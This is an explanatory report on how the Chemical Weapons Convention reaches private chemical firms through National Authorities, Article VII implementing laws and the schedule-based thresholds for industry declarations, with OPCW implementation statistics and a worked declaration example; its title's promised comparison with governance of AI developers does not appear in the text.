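# National authorities and industry declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and whether they suit the governance of frontier AI developers

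## Why a weapons treaty had to reach private chemical firms

States that join the Chemical Weapons Convention agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they own. The treaty entered into force on 29 April 1997 and now has 193 members, called States Parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. The treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers it from The Hague.

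The OPCW oversees the destruction of existing chemical weapons and works to keep new ones from appearing. The first job is close to done. According to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, States Parties have destroyed all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons that they declared. The OPCW confirmed on 7 July 2023 that the United States, the last declared possessor, had finished. That total covers only declared weapons, and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* records the destruction of 42 more munitions in Syria in August 2026.

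The second job has no end date and involves inspecting commercial plants. By the end of August 2025, inspectors had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, compared with 3,518 inspections related to the weapons themselves.

Commercial plants matter because much of what goes into a chemical weapon also goes into ordinary products. Armies used chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as weapons in the First World War, and factories today use all three in bulk to make plastics and other products. Thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes, is also a precursor of mustard gas, meaning a chemical used to make it. If the treaty had covered only arsenals and military factories, a government could have made precursors in a commercial plant, alongside the plant's usual output, and hidden only the last steps. A private group could have tried the same without any government knowing.

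Banning the chemicals would not have worked, because too much depends on them. Article VI of the treaty gives every State Party the right to produce, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, and it requires states and inspectors to apply the rules without hampering economic or technological development. So the plants had to keep running, and other states still needed some assurance about what the plants produced.

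### A definition by purpose

Article II of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines chemical weapons to include munitions and devices specifically designed to cause death or other harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with them. The definition also covers any toxic chemical or precursor, unless its holder intends it for a purpose that the treaty does not prohibit, and then only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Each of these counts alone or in combination, so a drum of nerve agent is a chemical weapon even if there is no shell to put it in.

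The two terms inside the definition are very wide. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its chemical action on life processes, whatever its origin and however its maker produced it. A precursor is any reactant that takes part, at any stage, in producing a toxic chemical. Read alone, these would sweep in a large share of industrial chemistry, and the exception for permitted purposes does the real sorting. Article II names four kinds of permitted purpose:

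- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The treaty defines which purposes are allowed, and a toxic chemical held for any other purpose is a weapon, as the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains. Specialists call this test the general purpose criterion. Its advantage is that it does not go out of date. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on a disarmament blog, points out that the negotiators wanted to cover chemicals that nobody had yet developed. For example, the British government holds that Russia used a Novichok nerve agent in England in 2018. The States Parties added the Novichok family to the treaty's lists two years later, but the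 agent already counted as a chemical weapon because of the purpose it was used for.

The condition about type and quantity, which the OPCW calls the principle of consistency, turns part of the question about motive into a question about stocks and equipment, which an outsider has some hope of answering. Suppose that a plastics maker holds many tonnes of hydrogen cyanide and runs a process that uses it up at a matching rate. The chemical and the amount both fit the stated purpose. The same tonnage held by a company with no such process would not fit, whatever the owner claimed.

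### Why the treaty also needs lists

A test based on a chemical's intended use is a poor basis for routine checks. If everyone holding a toxic chemical or precursor had to report it, a large part of the world's chemical industry would have to file reports, and inspectors still wouldn't know where to go first. Routine checks need a trigger that a plant manager can apply by looking up a chemical's name and measuring how much of it the plant has.

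Three lists, called schedules, provide that trigger by identifying chemicals for verification. In the treaty's words, they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Holding a listed chemical may therefore be lawful, and an unlisted one can still be a weapon.

Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous substances, such as the nerve agent sarin. Under the guidelines reprinted in the OPCW's guide to the lists (2019), a chemical is a candidate if a state has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a chemical weapon, or if it otherwise has a high potential for prohibited use, for instance because its structure closely resembles that of a known agent. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use, but the ban on them is not total. In 2025 the United Kingdom licensed 11 organisations to hold or work with them for pharmaceutical, medical or research purposes, according to the Department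 for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

Schedule 2 covers chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, that pose a significant risk and have some legitimate uses, but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals, such as phosgene, that could serve a weapons programme and that industry may make in very large amounts. From Schedule 1 to Schedule 3, the danger falls, commercial use rises and the reporting requirements get lighter. Tanzman and Kellman (2000) explain in *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that states must give a detailed technical description of a facility that makes Schedule 1 chemicals, while for a Schedule 3 plant site they report little more than its name, location and main activities. This is sensible, because applying the stricter requirements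 to so many ordinary businesses would overwhelm both them and the inspectors.

The treaty adds a further class, other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), for plants that make no scheduled chemicals. A plant site belongs to this class if it makes more than a set tonnage of "discrete organic chemicals", which the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero defines as all compounds of carbon other than its oxides, its sulphides and metal carbonates. Acetone, a common solvent, is one example. The treaty covers makers of such ordinary chemicals because a site that can synthesise organic chemicals in bulk has reactors, pipework and trained staff that a government might use to make weapons. The tonnage that triggers a report is lower where the product contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur. Sites that make only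 hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

This last class accounts for most of the plants that declare, at least in Britain. Sixty-six British organisations filed declarations in 2025 for discrete organic chemicals made the previous year, while comparable filings for the three schedules totalled ten.

The Convention's ban applies fully to chlorine, but routine declaration and inspection do not. Chlorine appears on no schedule, and because it is an element and not a compound of carbon, making it does not bring a plant into the OCPF class either. Yet the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* singles it out as a security concern, since industry uses it all over the world and attackers have recently used it as a weapon. Each state still has a general duty under Article VI to take the "necessary measures" to keep toxic chemicals to permitted purposes. The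 OPCW suggests measures such as reporting requirements, codes of practice and export controls, but leaves them to governments.

### The organs of the OPCW

The Conference of the States Parties is the principal of the OPCW's three organs. It meets every year, and each member has one vote. It adopts the budget, elects the Executive Council and appoints the Director-General. It seeks consensus on matters of substance, but if there is still none after a 24-hour delay, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting decides.

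The Executive Council has 41 members, who serve two-year terms. It supervises the permanent staff and considers doubts about compliance. The treaty divides the seats by region and, as a rule, reserves 16 of them for the states with the most significant chemical industries in each region: three of Africa's nine seats, four of Asia's nine, one of Eastern Europe's five, three of the seven for Latin America and the Caribbean, and five of the ten for Western European and other states. The governments with the most plants to open to inspection are therefore assured seats on the body that oversees the inspectors, which probably made the scheme easier for them to accept.

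The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, including its inspectors. Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat, became its head, the Director-General, in July 2026. States Parties file reports, called declarations, on their chemicals, plants and trade with the Secretariat, which sends inspectors to check them. Its staff may not take instructions from any government.

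The OPCW's Secretariat can only check and report. When it has a doubt about a state's compliance that it cannot settle with that state, it must inform the Council. The Council can then ask the state to correct the problem within a fixed time, inform all the other members, or refer the matter to the Conference with recommendations. In particularly grave and urgent cases, the Council takes the matter directly to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. These steps are all directed at governments, and none lets the OPCW act against a company.

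### From treaty to state to firm

The treaty binds companies only through their own country's law. The basic prohibitions in Article I apply only to States Parties. Article VI makes each state responsible for toxic chemicals in its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control, whoever owns them. The state must open scheduled chemicals, the facilities that handle them and other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) to verification, file declarations every year, and let inspectors in.

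Article VII requires each state to prohibit people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing anything the treaty forbids the state itself to do. The state must back this prohibition with criminal law that also covers its nationals abroad. It must also tell the OPCW which laws and administrative measures it has adopted, and designate or establish a National Authority, a government body that serves as the "national focal point" for dealings with the OPCW and other States Parties. The OPCW attaches great importance to these national measures, partly because its checks extend to private enterprises as well as government sites.

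In the United Kingdom, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to give the government the information it asks for and to admit OPCW inspectors. The UK National Authority, an office within the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, deals with about 350 organisations a year. It collects their figures through a secure online database, uses them to prepare the national declaration, and sends the declaration to the OPCW in The Hague. It submitted the declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, within the limit of 90 days from the end of the year. A firm that withholds its figures breaks British law, and the United Kingdom, as the State Party, is responsible to the OPCW for the missing information.

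Other countries' laws follow the same pattern, though the drafting differs. India's Act, most of which came into force on 1 July 2005, repeats the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon almost word for word (the text is on Indian Kanoon, a database of Indian law). This lets Indian courts apply the purpose test to Indian companies.

The treaty does not explain why firms report to their governments rather than directly to The Hague, so any account of the drafters' reasons is an inference from its articles. The most obvious reason is enforcement. An international inspectorate cannot pass a statute, fine a company or prosecute its directors, and Article VII leaves all of that to each state "in accordance with its constitutional processes". So a direct reporting duty would still have needed national law behind it.

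The treaty's drafters probably also wanted governments to be answerable for what their companies reported. If companies filed their own reports with the OPCW, a government could dismiss a false one as a dispute between the company and the inspectors. Under the treaty, the government makes the declaration and is itself embarrassed if it turns out to be wrong.

Secrecy was also a concern. Article VIII obliges the OPCW to verify in the least intrusive manner possible and to request only the information it needs. It also has the Secretariat correspond with States Parties and negotiate verification arrangements with them. Because a government stands between the OPCW and its country's firms, it can see what information about its industry is leaving the country, which matters to firms with trade secrets and ministries with military secrets.

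The OPCW normally learns about industry from what governments pass on, so it misses whatever a National Authority leaves out. Tanzman and Kellman warned in 2000 that if many states filed late or inaccurate declarations, evidence of a serious violation could be "lost in the noise". The problem is worse when the government is itself the violator, because it then controls the information the OPCW would normally receive about its plants.

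## What a National Authority does and what powers it needs

The OPCW's knowledge of a country's chemical industry depends on that country's National Authority. A government can meet the treaty's requirement to create one simply by notifying the OPCW that an existing ministry will do the job. But the ministry can make a chemical company hand over its production figures only if national law gives it that power, and many States Parties have been slow to pass the necessary laws.

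### What Article VII requires

Article VII has seven short paragraphs, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces in full. The first requires each state to back the treaty's ban with criminal law, though the duty varies by place and by person. It applies in full on the state's territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction. The state must also "not permit" the banned activity in places it merely controls. The text does not mention criminal law for those places, presumably because a state can control a place, such as occupied territory, where its own courts have no ordinary authority.

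The law covers nationals abroad only if they are "natural persons", meaning people rather than companies. A chemist who moves to another country to make sarin is still liable under his home state's law, even if his new country has no such law. The clause does not cover a company that makes sarin through a foreign subsidiary. The company's managers may be liable as individuals, but the host country has to deal with the subsidiary itself.

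Apart from the duties to designate a National Authority and report national laws, the other paragraphs are mostly about cooperation. States must give each other legal assistance, which matters when the evidence is in one country and the suspect in another. They must put the safety of people and the environment first, protect information the OPCW shares in confidence, and help the Technical Secretariat.

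Of these duties, Article VII sets a deadline only for naming a National Authority, which a state must do when the treaty enters into force for it. The paragraph on criminal law has no deadline. This probably helps explain why almost every member has an authority but far fewer have a complete set of laws.

Article VII also leaves open what a complete set would contain. In 2013 the States Parties settled on seven "initial measures", the minimum for a country that has neither chemical weapons nor any plant it must declare. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists them:

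- definitions of the treaty's terms;
- controls on scheduled and toxic chemicals, with reporting of imports and exports of scheduled ones;
- prohibitions;
- penalties;
- criminal law that covers nationals abroad;
- a legal basis for issuing regulations;
- a National Authority.

A country with declarable plants needs more, including a system for declarations, licences for facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals, access for inspectors and protection for confidential information.

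### From finding a firm to prosecuting one

The OPCW's *Model Decree on the Establishment of a National Authority* (2008), a template for governments, lists eleven functions that a state must be able to carry out and says that all of them involve the authority to some degree. Most of these functions are carried out in sequence, and each step requires a particular legal power.

The authority first has to find the firms it regulates. The official reasons for India's Act of 2000, which Indian Kanoon reproduces, mention the need to collect data continuously and on a schedule from industrial units scattered across the country. Under the model decree, the authority keeps a national registry of regulated activities and runs outreach so that companies learn the rules. It needs a law that obliges firms to come forward, and access to information held by customs offices and other ministries so that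 it can also find firms that don't know the law or don't obey it.

The National Authority then has to get figures from firms that may prefer to keep them private. The model decree lets it demand relevant information from any person or company, which includes traders and customers as well as declared plants. The demand needs to be backed by a penalty, because otherwise a firm can ignore it and the government must file its declaration late or incomplete.

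Some of the figures will be wrong, so the authority has to check them. The OPCW's *National Implementation Framework* (2019), a planning guide for National Authorities, recommends comparing information from different sources to find discrepancies before the country submits its declaration. For instance, what a producer says it sold to a customer should match what the customer says it bought. This comparison catches only errors that make two sets of records disagree. To find a production line that nobody has mentioned, officials have to visit the plant, which requires a right of entry. The model decree includes national inspectors in square brackets, as an option that governments can leave out.

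The authority compiles the national declaration and sends it to the OPCW, company secrets included. It needs a legal basis for passing those secrets on, and its staff need a legal duty to keep them confidential. The confidentiality paragraph in Article VII covers only what a state receives from the OPCW, so national law has to protect what firms tell their own government. A firm that expects leaks has a strong reason to report as little as it can.

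When OPCW inspectors come, the authority accompanies them to the site and helps provide the documents they need. National law has to require the firm to admit the inspectors and its staff to assist them. The law must also allow for challenge inspections, in which another State Party that suspects a breach can have inspectors sent at short notice to any place in the country. The right of entry therefore has to cover undeclared sites as well as declared plants, because a secret plant would not have been declared.

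Questions about a declaration can arrive long after it is submitted. To answer them, the authority has to go back to a firm that may have changed its staff or discarded the records. The OPCW guide suggests that authorities require declared sites to keep the records behind their declarations. The authority's power to demand information must also continue after the yearly filing, or the firm can treat the matter as closed.

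Work with Schedule 1 chemicals requires permission in advance as well as reports afterwards. Licensing controls production only if the licensing body can refuse a licence and producing without one is a crime. Some National Authorities issue licences themselves. In other countries, the OPCW notes, an existing licensing ministry continues to issue them and consults the National Authority about each application. A few countries also require licences for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants.

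The police and the courts usually handle prosecution, while the authority alerts them to suspected violations and supplies what it knows. Prosecutors need an offence they can charge, with definitions that match the treaty's. According to the OPCW, some states have trouble with this because they put the ban into a general penal code that has no place for the treaty's definitions. Others rely on a catch-all clause that gives terms in domestic law the meaning they have in international agreements, but a defendant could argue that a criminal law should spell out what it forbids.

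Governments have found it easier to pass criminal laws than to build a reporting system. As of 31 July 2025, 150 States Parties reported a full set of penalties for breaking the treaty's basic prohibitions, while 118 reported a full declaration system for other chemical production facilities. Part of the difference is harmless, because a country without such plants does not need the system. But a country that has the plants and only the penalties can punish someone for a chemical attack but cannot require a factory's operator to declare what it produces.

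### Where governments put the authority

States may organise the authority however they like. Most commonly it is an inter-ministerial body, usually under the foreign ministry and sometimes under the defence or industry ministry. The model decree suggests a board to take decisions and a small secretariat to do the daily work. Its sample board has 13 members, including representatives of customs, the police, a university and the chemical industry association.

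India chose a dedicated body with its own statute. Such a body's powers do not depend on another ministry's goodwill, and officials with no other task can build up knowledge of the plants and of the treaty's intricate reporting rules. But a country with three declarable plants could hardly justify the cost, and even a dedicated body depends on customs for trade data and on the police for enforcement.

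China uses an inter-ministerial mechanism with local offices. The country has many chemical plants, and local officials can find and visit firms that a central office would know only from a form. Each ministry also brings the powers it already has. The likely weaknesses are uneven standards across provinces and divided responsibility, since each ministry can assume that another is handling a problem. Local officials may also be reluctant to trouble a large local employer.

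Britain made a unit of an economic ministry its National Authority. Such a ministry already knows the industry and can add the work to an existing office at modest expense. But a ministry that exists to help business may hesitate to prosecute companies, and a small unit in a large department can lose staff when priorities change.

France went furthest in dividing the work, at least as the OPCW described it in 2008. The foreign minister is the National Authority and sends the declarations to The Hague, but the industry minister compiles them for civilian plants and the defence minister for military sites. The interior minister handles old chemical munitions, and the customs minister imports and exports. Each task goes to people who know it, although a single inspection can involve several ministries. The United States also spreads the work over several departments. Portugal got its expertise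 more simply, by placing its secretariat in a scientific research institute that supports the foreign ministry.

The OPCW does not publish results by type of authority, so nobody can tell from its figures which type works best. India, China, Britain and France all have laws that cover the seven initial measures. An authority's legal powers and resources probably matter more than where it sits in government. The OPCW's guide similarly says that authorities need money, staff and knowledge to coordinate everyone else.

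### The action plan of 2003 and what followed

Six years after the treaty entered into force, many members had still not done the legal work. Spence (2005), in *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation*, writes that the response began at the first review conference, in May 2003. The States Parties there called on governments that had not yet reported their laws to do so, and to say what problems they had met and what help they needed. They also agreed to draw up a plan of action. At the starting point in October 2003, about 60% of members had told the OPCW about their measures, and about a third claimed to have laws in all the key areas, according to an unsigned blog post, *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025). The post is a weak source for these numbers, though they fit the urgency the States Parties showed.

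The Conference adopted the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003) on 24 October 2003. According to an American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, India and Iran had threatened to block it. The American ambassador and the Spanish diplomat steering the talks met both delegations, and they agreed on two points. The plan would call it "imperative" for members to meet their obligations by the Conference's tenth session, in November 2005. At that session the Conference would "consider and decide upon appropriate measures, if necessary". The words "if necessary" left open whether a state that missed the deadline would face any consequence.

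In November 2005, the Conference adopted the OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action* (2005), which opens by reaffirming the obligation that members were supposed to have met by then under the plan. The Conference adopted further decisions in 2007, 2008 and 2009, the last of which invited the Secretariat to report on national laws every year. In 2013, ten years after the plan, 47 States Parties still had no law on record. That year the members also replaced their criteria for judging national laws, which they considered obsolete and ineffective, with the seven initial measures and the additional ones for countries with industry. The 2003 figure of a third is therefore not strictly comparable with later figures.

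The table gives the number of States Parties that reported each measure to the OPCW. Only the first row includes partial laws.

| Measure | 2013 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any national implementing law | 142 | 166 |
| Laws covering all seven initial measures | 107 | 130 |
| No law reported | 47 | 27 |
| Criminal law that covers nationals abroad | 122 | 132 |
| Legal basis for issuing regulations | 95 | 142 |
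| Declaration system for other chemical production facilities | 96 | 118 |
| Licensing of facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals | 93 | 114 |
| Access for inspectors | 95 | 118 |
| Protection of confidential information | 94 | 127 |

By July 2025, 192 of the 193 States Parties had a National Authority, and only Somalia lacked one. This count doesn't show whether those authorities have the powers they need. Somalia and 26 other states have no reported law, so as far as the OPCW knows, 26 of the existing authorities have no specific law supporting them. Such an authority can receive letters from the OPCW, but it probably cannot compel anyone to answer them.

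Most of the gaps are in three regions. All 23 Eastern European members have laws covering the seven measures, as do 26 of the 29 in the Western group. The proportion falls to 38 of 56 in Asia, 18 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 25 of 52 in Africa. Many of the states with no law, such as Tuvalu and Tonga, have little chemical industry, so the total is less alarming than it looks. But these states also include Libya and Syria, which both once had chemical arsenals, and Kenya, a member since the treaty took effect. A private group that wanted to make a chemical weapon would also have reason to prefer a country where doing so was not yet a specific crime.

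Money and size do not fully explain why some states lack complete laws to implement the Convention. Iceland, Kuwait and Bahrain have only partial laws. The OPCW attributes the difficulty in the three Western states that lag (Iceland, Andorra and San Marino) to priorities.

### How far to trust the figures

All these numbers come from governments' reports about themselves. In March 2025 the Secretariat asked every State Party for an update, and 136 replied. It generally left the status of the others unchanged, so some entries are very old. Kiribati and Niue, for example, count among the 130 states with complete laws, but both last sent an update in 2010, three years before the seven measures were defined. The Secretariat may have judged them from legal texts it already held. But only 159 states have supplied the text of any of their laws, so at least seven of the 166 that report having one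 have never shown it to the OPCW.

Even some active governments reported less complete laws in 2025 than in earlier years, and the Secretariat had to ask them which version was right. The number of states that report full rules on initial declarations, the first declarations a country makes about its plants, fell from 177 in 2013 to 159 in 2025. States seem more likely to have corrected earlier overstatements than to have repealed these rules in large numbers. An online platform, in use since 2020, now lets the Secretariat compare a state's answers from year to year, but only 40% of the 2025 submissions came through it.

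The states that the OPCW most needs to hear from are the least likely to reply. Of the 27 states with no reported law, nine answered the request. Nine States Parties, six of which joined before 2005, have never submitted anything about their laws. A state that stays silent may have passed a law without reporting it, or its officials may have abandoned a draft years ago.

Governments mostly attribute the delay to administrative and political problems. Their authorities have few staff, and records are lost when those staff move on. Some officials told the Secretariat that they had no overview of their own country's laws on the subject because other ministries did not tell them about changes. Newly elected politicians have to learn about the treaty from the beginning. In several countries, the ministries involved cannot agree, nobody is able to draft the bill, or other problems are more pressing.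 A state that did not want to be bound would have little reason to say so, but these explanations are plausible for most of the countries concerned.

National laws also need to keep up with changes to the schedules. The Novichok agents and other chemicals entered Schedule 1 on 7 June 2020. Five years later, 82 States Parties had brought the change into national law or had not needed to, and 12 were working on it. The remaining 99 had not acted or had not told the OPCW. Some of this is due to how the laws are drafted. In some legal systems, a law that refers directly to the treaty's lists can follow them automatically, while a law that reprints the lists has to be amended when they change. In a country where the old list still applies, a prosecutor could charge the use of a Novichok agent as a weapon under the general prohibition, but the licensing rules for Schedule 1 might not cover the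 chemical.

A complete set of laws does not guarantee a law-abiding government. Russia is one of the 130.

### What help the OPCW offers

The OPCW cannot legislate for its members, so it tries to make legislating easier. Its staff review draft laws clause by clause and point out what is missing. In the year to July 2025 they did this for six states and held joint review sessions with officials from Namibia and from São Tomé and Príncipe. Governments can start from a ready-made legislative kit, and the 2019 planning guide helps an authority identify its gaps and write an action plan for the next two or three years.

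Other programmes address the shortage of experience and political attention. National Authorities meet each year, both globally and by region. A mentoring scheme pairs an established authority with one that needs support, and the two exchange visits. Recent pairs were India with Kenya, Malaysia with Sri Lanka, and the United States with Guatemala. Delegates from 23 African states attended a conference in April 2025, where they acted out scenarios to practise arguing for a law at home. The Influential Visitors Programme brings politicians to The Hague when their country is close to adopting a bill. The Marshall Islands sent a delegation with three members of parliament in July 2025, and the delegation left with a timetable for passing the bill.

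The results are modest so far. The number of states with complete laws rose from 128 to 130 between the 2024 and 2025 reports, with the addition of the Philippines and Samoa. The OPCW says its closer contact with Pacific governments contributed to Samoa's progress. São Tomé and Príncipe submitted the text of a law for the first time. The OPCW reports only that it expects noticeable progress from the mentoring visits. The totals don't show how many of these governments would have acted without help.

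Since 2013 the number of states with complete laws has grown by just under two a year, and at that pace the other 63 would need more than three decades. Twenty-five of the 27 states with no law have told the OPCW that they have a draft. However, some drafts among the 63 have been stuck for years, and the Gambia, Niger and Somalia have dropped theirs and plan to start again.

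## How a plant's activity becomes a declaration

A State Party has to declare an industrial site by name only if a plant there made, or in some cases used, more than a set quantity of a chemical in a calendar year. Smaller amounts may still count towards the country's totals, and some activity is not reported outside the firm. The Convention's Verification Annex sets the quantities. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) gives National Authorities guidance on applying them, but it is not binding.

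What a firm has to count depends on a few definitions. Producing a chemical means forming it by a chemical reaction, and consuming it means turning it into another chemical. Processing is a physical step, such as purifying or diluting, that leaves the chemical unchanged. Repackaging and onward distribution do not count as processing, so a warehouse that fills small bottles from large drums does not have to make a site declaration. Forming an intermediate counts as production even if it is consumed inside a closed process, provided it is stable enough to be drawn off.

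The rules also distinguish a plant from a plant site. A plant is a fairly self-contained building or area with one or more production units. A plant site is the whole factory, made up of one or more plants under a single operational control and the offices, laboratories and warehouses they share.

### The quantities that trigger a declaration

The figures below come from two pages of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, both of which reproduce the Annex. The Schedule 2 figures are from *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, and those for other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) are from *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*. Where a row gives a figure, the site has to exceed it.

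| Class | Activity that counts | Quantity in a year | Years that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, at a state's single small-scale facility or for protective purposes | Production | Any amount | Past year and coming year |
| Schedule 1, at other facilities for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes | Production | 100 g in total | Past year and coming year |
| Schedule 2A, chemical with an asterisk | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | Any of the past three years, or the coming year |
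| Schedule 2A, other chemicals | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | Any of the past three years, or the coming year |
| Schedule 2B | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | Any of the past three years, or the coming year |
| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | Past year or coming year |
| OCPF, unscheduled organic chemicals | Production by synthesis | 200 tonnes across the site | Past year |
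| OCPF, unscheduled organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Production by synthesis | 30 tonnes of one chemical in a plant | Past year |

A state may make Schedule 1 chemicals for any permitted purpose at only one site, its single small-scale facility. Britain's is at Porton Down, its defence laboratory. A research laboratory that makes less than 100 g of Schedule 1 chemicals a year does not have to be declared internationally, although national law may still require a licence. Part A of Schedule 2 lists toxic chemicals, and part B lists precursors. The asterisk in part A marks only BZ, an incapacitating agent.

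Outside Schedule 1, the quantity that triggers a declaration ranges from 1 kg to 200 tonnes. Higher thresholds apply to fewer activities. Schedule 2 covers users as well as makers, while Schedule 3 covers only makers. A cosmetics company that buys 500 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, from a domestic supplier and uses all of it therefore makes no site declaration for it.

Under the three-year rule for Schedule 2, a government must keep declaring a site for a time after the activity there stops. If a site consumed 2 tonnes of a Schedule 2B chemical in 2023 and none afterwards, its government still has to declare it for 2024 and 2025. A firm therefore can't avoid declaration by pausing the activity for a year.

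At the end of 2024, 80 States Parties had 5,502 declarable facilities (OPCW, 2025). Of these, 4,617 were OCPFs, 457 were Schedule 2 facilities, 400 were Schedule 3 and 28 were Schedule 1.

### Mixtures

Much of industry handles scheduled chemicals only in mixtures. The Annex requires a declaration for a weak mixture of a Schedule 2 chemical only if the chemical's total weight and ease of recovery would pose a risk to the treaty's purpose. The States Parties later turned this test into percentages. Since 2000 they have exempted mixtures with 30% or less of a Schedule 2B or Schedule 3 chemical. They agreed on a 1% limit for Schedule 2A chemicals only in 2009, twelve years after the treaty took effect. Governments may also omit mixtures with between 1% and 10% of a Schedule 2A chemical from their national production, processing and consumption totals if the yearly amount is under 10 kg for BZ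 or under 1 tonne for other Schedule 2A chemicals.

When a mixture is above the limit, a firm reports only the amount of the scheduled chemical in it. The OPCW's handbook gives the example of a plant that consumed 12 tonnes of a 65% solution of a Schedule 2B chemical. The solution contained 7.8 tonnes of the chemical, which is declared as 7.80 tonnes because governments declare scheduled chemicals to three significant figures.

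The 30% rule is easy to apply, but it ignores weight, which the Annex mentions. A thousand tonnes of a 29% solution contains 290 tonnes of the chemical, but a company that buys and uses the solution has nothing to declare. The plant that made the chemical would normally have declared its production, so the OPCW would know that the chemical existed but not where it went. The treaty's general ban still covers the buyer, whatever the concentration. OCPFs have no exemption for weak mixtures.

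### One site and three chemicals

Suppose a plant site has three plants. The first consumes 3 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2B chemical, to make an additive for plastics. The second produces 25 tonnes of phosphorus oxychloride, a Schedule 3 chemical that has many industrial uses but can also be used to make nerve agents. The third synthesises 45 tonnes of a phosphorus-based insecticide that is not on any schedule.

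| Chemical | Declared for the site | Entered in national totals | Not reported to the OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiodiglycol, 3 tonnes consumed | Yes, because it exceeds 1 tonne | Yes, under consumption | Names of suppliers and customers |
| Phosphorus oxychloride, 25 tonnes produced | No, because it is below 30 tonnes | Yes, under production | Which site made it, and for what use |
| Insecticide, 45 tonnes synthesised | Yes, because it exceeds 30 tonnes and contains phosphorus | No, because OCPFs have no national totals | Its name and exact tonnage |

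The thiodiglycol entry is the most detailed. The government must give the name and address of the site and its operator, the building where the plant stands, the plant's main activities, and whether the plant handles only this chemical or several. It states the amount as 3.00 tonnes and identifies the type of product the thiodiglycol went into. It also gives the plant's capacity to produce the chemical, here zero.

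The OPCW receives much less information about the insecticide. It gets the site's name, address and main activities, the approximate number of plants, and a production range. The lowest range is "under 200 tonnes", so a plant that made 45 tonnes falls in the same range as one that made 190.

The government reports the site's phosphorus oxychloride to the OPCW only as part of a national total, which the treaty calls aggregate national data. If the site had bought the 25 tonnes from another domestic firm and used them up, it would not have had to report them. If it had made 31 tonnes, the government would have had to declare the site under Schedule 3 as well.

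The insecticide result depends just as much on how the plant divides its output between products. Had it made 25 tonnes of one insecticide and 20 of another instead of 45 tonnes of one, neither would have passed 30 tonnes. The site's total output of unscheduled organic chemicals would also have been far below 200 tonnes, so it would not have counted as an OCPF. The 30-tonne threshold catches large runs of one chemical, which helps to find plants that could make a weapon in quantity, but it misses flexible plants that make many products in small batches.

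None of the three quantities would expose the site to routine inspection. Routine inspection starts at 10 tonnes for Schedule 2B chemicals and 200 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals and OCPFs, according to *Thresholds*, a page from India's National Authority (NACWC).

The thresholds for national totals are the same size as those for sites but apply to the whole country. If one British firm consumed 600 kg of thiodiglycol and another 700 kg, neither would pass the 1-tonne threshold for a site, but their combined 1.3 tonnes would pass the threshold for the country. A National Authority can discover this only by collecting figures from firms below the site threshold. The OPCW lets each government decide how to collect them.

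OPCW members had still not agreed on guidelines for national totals of Schedule 3 production when the organisation revised its handbook in 2022. If the invented site were its country's only maker of phosphorus oxychloride, its 25 tonnes might or might not be included in the national totals, depending on the government.

### The calendar and the filing

Governments report most scheduled activity twice, first as a forecast and then as an account of what happened. Forecasts are due at least 90 days before the year begins for Schedule 1 facilities and at least 60 days before for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites, so the deadlines for 2026 were 2 October and 1 November 2025. If a firm later plans activity that the forecast left out, its government must declare it at least five days before it starts. The account of past activity is due within 90 days after the year ends, which for 2026 means by 31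 March 2027. Governments report OCPFs only in this account, by updating the country's list of sites.

A state that joins the treaty has to file its first declarations within 30 days, which is very little time for a government that may not yet have a law requiring firms to supply the information.

The forecast for a Schedule 2 site includes the periods when the firm expects the plant to produce, process or consume the chemical, so the OPCW knows when inspectors could see the process running. The Technical Secretariat can also compare the forecast with the reported result, although the firm supplies both.

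Since 2020 the OPCW has offered National Authorities a free program, the Electronic Declaration Information System, for compiling the national declaration. Firms can also use it to submit their data. Governments can send confidential material to The Hague through the OPCW's encrypted exchange system or with an official representative. They can still file on paper. The handbook includes advice on paper weight and margin width for these filings, and a request not to use red paper because it scans badly. If a state submits both paper and electronic versions, the paper one prevails.

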